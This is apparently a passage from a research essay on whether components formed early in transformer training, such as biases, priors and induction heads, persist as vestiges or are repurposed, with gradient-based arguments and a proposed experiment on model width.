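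The unused bias table is also a small example of how a leftover can persist. With the gate at zero, the table gets no gradient, and at the learning rate and weight decay used, it should keep more than 97% of its size until the end of training. When Yang and colleagues restored the gates to their untrained setting, accuracy in a larger model fell from 73.1% to 43.2%, although this also restored the token-similarity bias, which may have caused part of the drop. A closed gate stops the table from running, so it isn't a vestige, but the unused biases could still interfere when switched back on.

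Gradually fading out the prior also worked on a task that requires induction, but a model could learn in-context linear regression without the prior. Its loss was 0.072, compared with 0.065 for a model whose prior was faded out. So early structure was essential only where the model couldn't learn the task directly. The largest model had about 265,000 parameters, and the experimenters supplied the prior, so the result shows that lasting dependence on early structure is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

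The freely trained model's prior formed early and remained in place, but removing it destroyed the model's ability to do the task. A component's early origin is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer needs it.

### Why vestiges might persist or disappear

The best reason to expect vestiges is that gradient descent has no reason to remove something that does no harm. Let o be a head's output at one position and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, including any effect through later layers. Scaling the output down by a small fraction ε changes the loss by about

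−ε (g · o)

If later layers either cancel the head's output exactly or don't use it, g · o is zero and the loss gradient does not push the output to shrink. Weight decay still shrinks the head's weights, but in language models it can be too slow to erase them before training ends.

This protection lasts only if the head's output is harmless on nearly every token. Suppose a head raises the loss by 0.1 nats on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 nats on the other half. The average effect is zero, but if anything in the text distinguishes the two halves, training can adjust W_Q and W_K so that the head attends to a sink on the harmful half and keeps its old pattern on the other. The head would then be useful again, on a narrower range of text.

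The best reason to expect leftovers from early training to disappear is that different functions compete for the same weights. An attention head can stay as it is only if its old function does no harm and no small change to its weights would improve the model's predictions. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a head that is no longer needed for its old function can change to improve anything else the model predicts badly. In OLMoE, for example, a former induction head became a duplicate-token head.

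Heads also share limited space in the residual stream. In a standard transformer, the heads of one layer can together write to as many dimensions as the stream has. Across 12 layers, the heads' outputs have 12 times as many dimensions as the stream, so they must overlap. A head that keeps writing an obsolete signal is likely to interfere with other signals, unless it writes rarely or later layers can filter the obsolete signal out.

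Both arguments depend on how much spare capacity a model has. If competition removes leftovers, wider models trained on the same text should keep more of them, just as Singh and colleagues' wider models kept in-context learning for longer. An experimenter could test this by training models that differ only in width and applying the same checkpoint, ablation and revival tests to each.
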